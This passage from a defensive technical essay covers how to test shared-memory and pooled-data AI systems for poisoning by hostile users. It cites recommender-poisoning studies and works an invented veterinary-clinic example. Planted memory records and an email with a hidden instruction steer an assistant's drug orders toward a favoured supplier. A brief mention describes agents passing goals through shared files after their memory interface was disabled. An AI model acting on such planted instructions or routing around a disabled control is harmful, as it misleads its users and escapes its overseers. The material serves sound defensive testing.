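That schedule results from a search that picks the most similar examples, regardless of whose they are, rather than from an explicit rule. Such a search would also accept an attacker's example if it were similar enough, so a provider that wants a guarantee must also limit the number of borrowed entries. In ShareMem's tests of language models, other people's experience likewise stopped helping once users had their own. Those tests included no hostile users, so they support only the part of the argument about benefit.

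### How to test a design

A provider can measure cross-user influence in its own product by planting test accounts and comparing results with and without them. The procedure is the same for a recommender, a common model and a shared memory:

1. Make a copy of the system, so that no real user receives planted content.
2. Write down the outcome the imaginary attacker wants, such as a certain answer to a certain request, before running anything.
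3. Create test users who differ in how much history they have, how unusual they are and what they ask about.
4. Create hostile test accounts that can do only what an ordinary user can do, and let them try several attacks, including ones aimed at a single test user.
5. Run the same requests with and without the hostile accounts. If the pool affects training, train the model again for each comparison, with several random starting points.
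6. Replace the hostile accounts with the same number of harmless ones and run the requests again, to see how much any new data would change.
7. Report the average effect, the effect on the worst-affected user and the uncertainty of both.
8. Repeat the test after the provider retrains the model or changes the rules for the pool.

Testing with only one standard attack can mislead. In the *RecAD* benchmark, Wang and colleagues trained recommenders on clean data, added fake users, retrained and compared the results. The AIA attack raised the share of users with the promoted item in their top 50 from 0.03% to 42.8% on Amazon game reviews, but only from 3.0% to 4.6% on films. Fake accounts with random profiles lowered the share on all three datasets, so a provider that tried only those would have concluded that attacks backfire.

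An average across all users can hide the ones an attack affects most. In *Improving the Shortest Plank*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that a given attack affects only a minority of a recommender's users, and that the group keeps changing. They trained two recommenders on poisoned data and checked ten times during training which users had a promoted item in their top 50 recommendations. Most users never had one there, and almost none had one in all ten checks. Among users who had one at some point, most gained or lost it more than once. These checks were within one training process, but separate retraining would probably change the group too, so one test can easily miss someone whom the next version will expose.

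Zhang and colleagues also found that attacks more often affected the users whose behavior the model fitted best. This seems to contradict the advice that newcomers need the most protection. The likely explanation is that an ordinary recommender doesn't give the pool less weight as it learns about a user. If it has learned a user's pattern precisely, it also responds precisely to fake accounts that follow that pattern. A test therefore needs to include established users as well as new ones.

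The effect of an attack on the worst-affected user is hard to measure because some users will look badly affected by chance. Suppose a harmful answer appears in 2% of runs even without an attack, and the provider tests 200 users ten times each. About three of them will get the harmful answer at least twice, an apparent rate of 20% or more, even if the attack has no effect. The provider can correct for this by using one set of runs to find the worst-affected user and a fresh set to measure the effect on that user.

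A test that finds no successful attacks can also miss a low success rate. If the attack succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no success in 300 independent runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 1%. So 300 runs without a success rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 1%. To rule out rates above 0.1% with the same confidence, the provider needs about 3,000 runs.

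The runs must also be independent. Asking one retrained model 300 questions tests a single training run 300 times. If the attack works in one training run out of ten, that test will miss it nine times out of ten. Independent runs are easy with a shared memory, since the provider can restore the copy and let the hostile account write its records again. Retraining a large language model 300 times is not feasible, so the report should give a much wider range for the attack's success rate.

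### A worked example

Suppose a chain of veterinary clinics wants an assistant for its 600 employees. The assistant would write up visits, explain clinic procedures, and prepare orders for drugs and supplies. The chain, the attack and all the results below are invented.

The designer starts with an inventory of the data that could change what an employee gets:

| Data | Who can write it | Choice |
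|---|---|---|
| Base model | The outside company that supplies it | A fixed version, with a new test before each upgrade |
| Writing style and usual clinic | The employee | Private |
| Preferred length of visit notes | The employee, with the staff average as a starting point | Pooled at first, then almost private |
| Procedures for common tasks | Any employee | To be tested |
| Files in team folders | Everyone on the team | Treated as an open shared memory |
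| Votes on answers | Any employee | Collected for reports, not for training |

The team folders are easy to overlook. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes agents that passed goals to each other through shared files after someone disabled their memory interface. The designer therefore has the assistant show its source whenever it relies on a team file.

The length of visit notes is a single number that the assistant estimates by averaging, so the formula for λ applies directly. The designer finds that the length of one employee's notes has a standard deviation of 60 words, and employees' preferred lengths have a standard deviation of 40 words. If at most 12 of the 600 employees are hostile and the averaging rule is as good as possible, κ is 12/576, or about 0.02. The best λ is then 0.68 after one note, 0.18 after ten and 0.04 after 50.

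Deciding about the procedures is harder. The designer imagines that an employee has a financial interest in a supplier and wants a manager at another clinic to order that supplier's overpriced painkiller. The designer creates 30 test users, including ten new employees, and tests three designs with ten runs for each user. In every run, a hostile account first makes ordinary requests that leave five records in the pool, if the design has one. The test user then asks for an order.

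| Design | Tasks completed, new staff | Tasks completed, established staff | Orders changed, all test users | Orders changed, worst-affected manager, fresh runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private memory | 58% | 74% | 0 of 300 | 0 of 30 |
| Reviewed procedures | 66% | 75% | 9 of 300 | 8 of 30 |
| Open shared memory | 67% | 73% | 36 of 300 | 24 of 30 |

The designer drops open memory because it is much more dangerous than reviewed procedures and hardly more helpful to new staff. Reviewed procedures help new staff by eight points, and under them the attack changes only 3% of orders on average. But it changes 27% of the orders of one manager, who was asking for a drug that nobody had ordered before.

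The designer reads the records from those runs and finds that the reviewer approved a procedure containing a link to the supplier's catalog. The link looked helpful, and no honest procedure for that drug existed as an alternative. The designer then adds ordinary program code that removes names and links from shared procedures. The assistant now looks up suppliers in a list that only the purchasing department can edit.

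The designer also tests for attacks from outside the company by sending the test users an email in which a supplier has hidden an instruction to remember that supplier as the preferred source. Microsoft has found real attempts like this from companies in 14 industries. The email changed 6 of 300 orders before the approved list existed, even with fully private memory, and changes none with the list in place.

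The designer then repeats the original attack on the revised design in 300 fresh runs for the manager alone, and none of the orders change. The attack's true success rate could still be as high as about 1%. The clinics place 40 such orders a week, so as many as 20 a year could go to the wrong supplier if someone attacked every order. The designer considers this too many for drugs and has the assistant ask a person to confirm the supplier and price before it sends an order.

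The designer decides to share reviewed procedures and keep preferences private. Established staff gained only one point from sharing, so the assistant will use shared procedures for them only in tasks they have not done before. The designer schedules the same tests for every base model upgrade or change to the review rules, with new hostile records each time, because a system adjusted only to stop the old records may fail against others.
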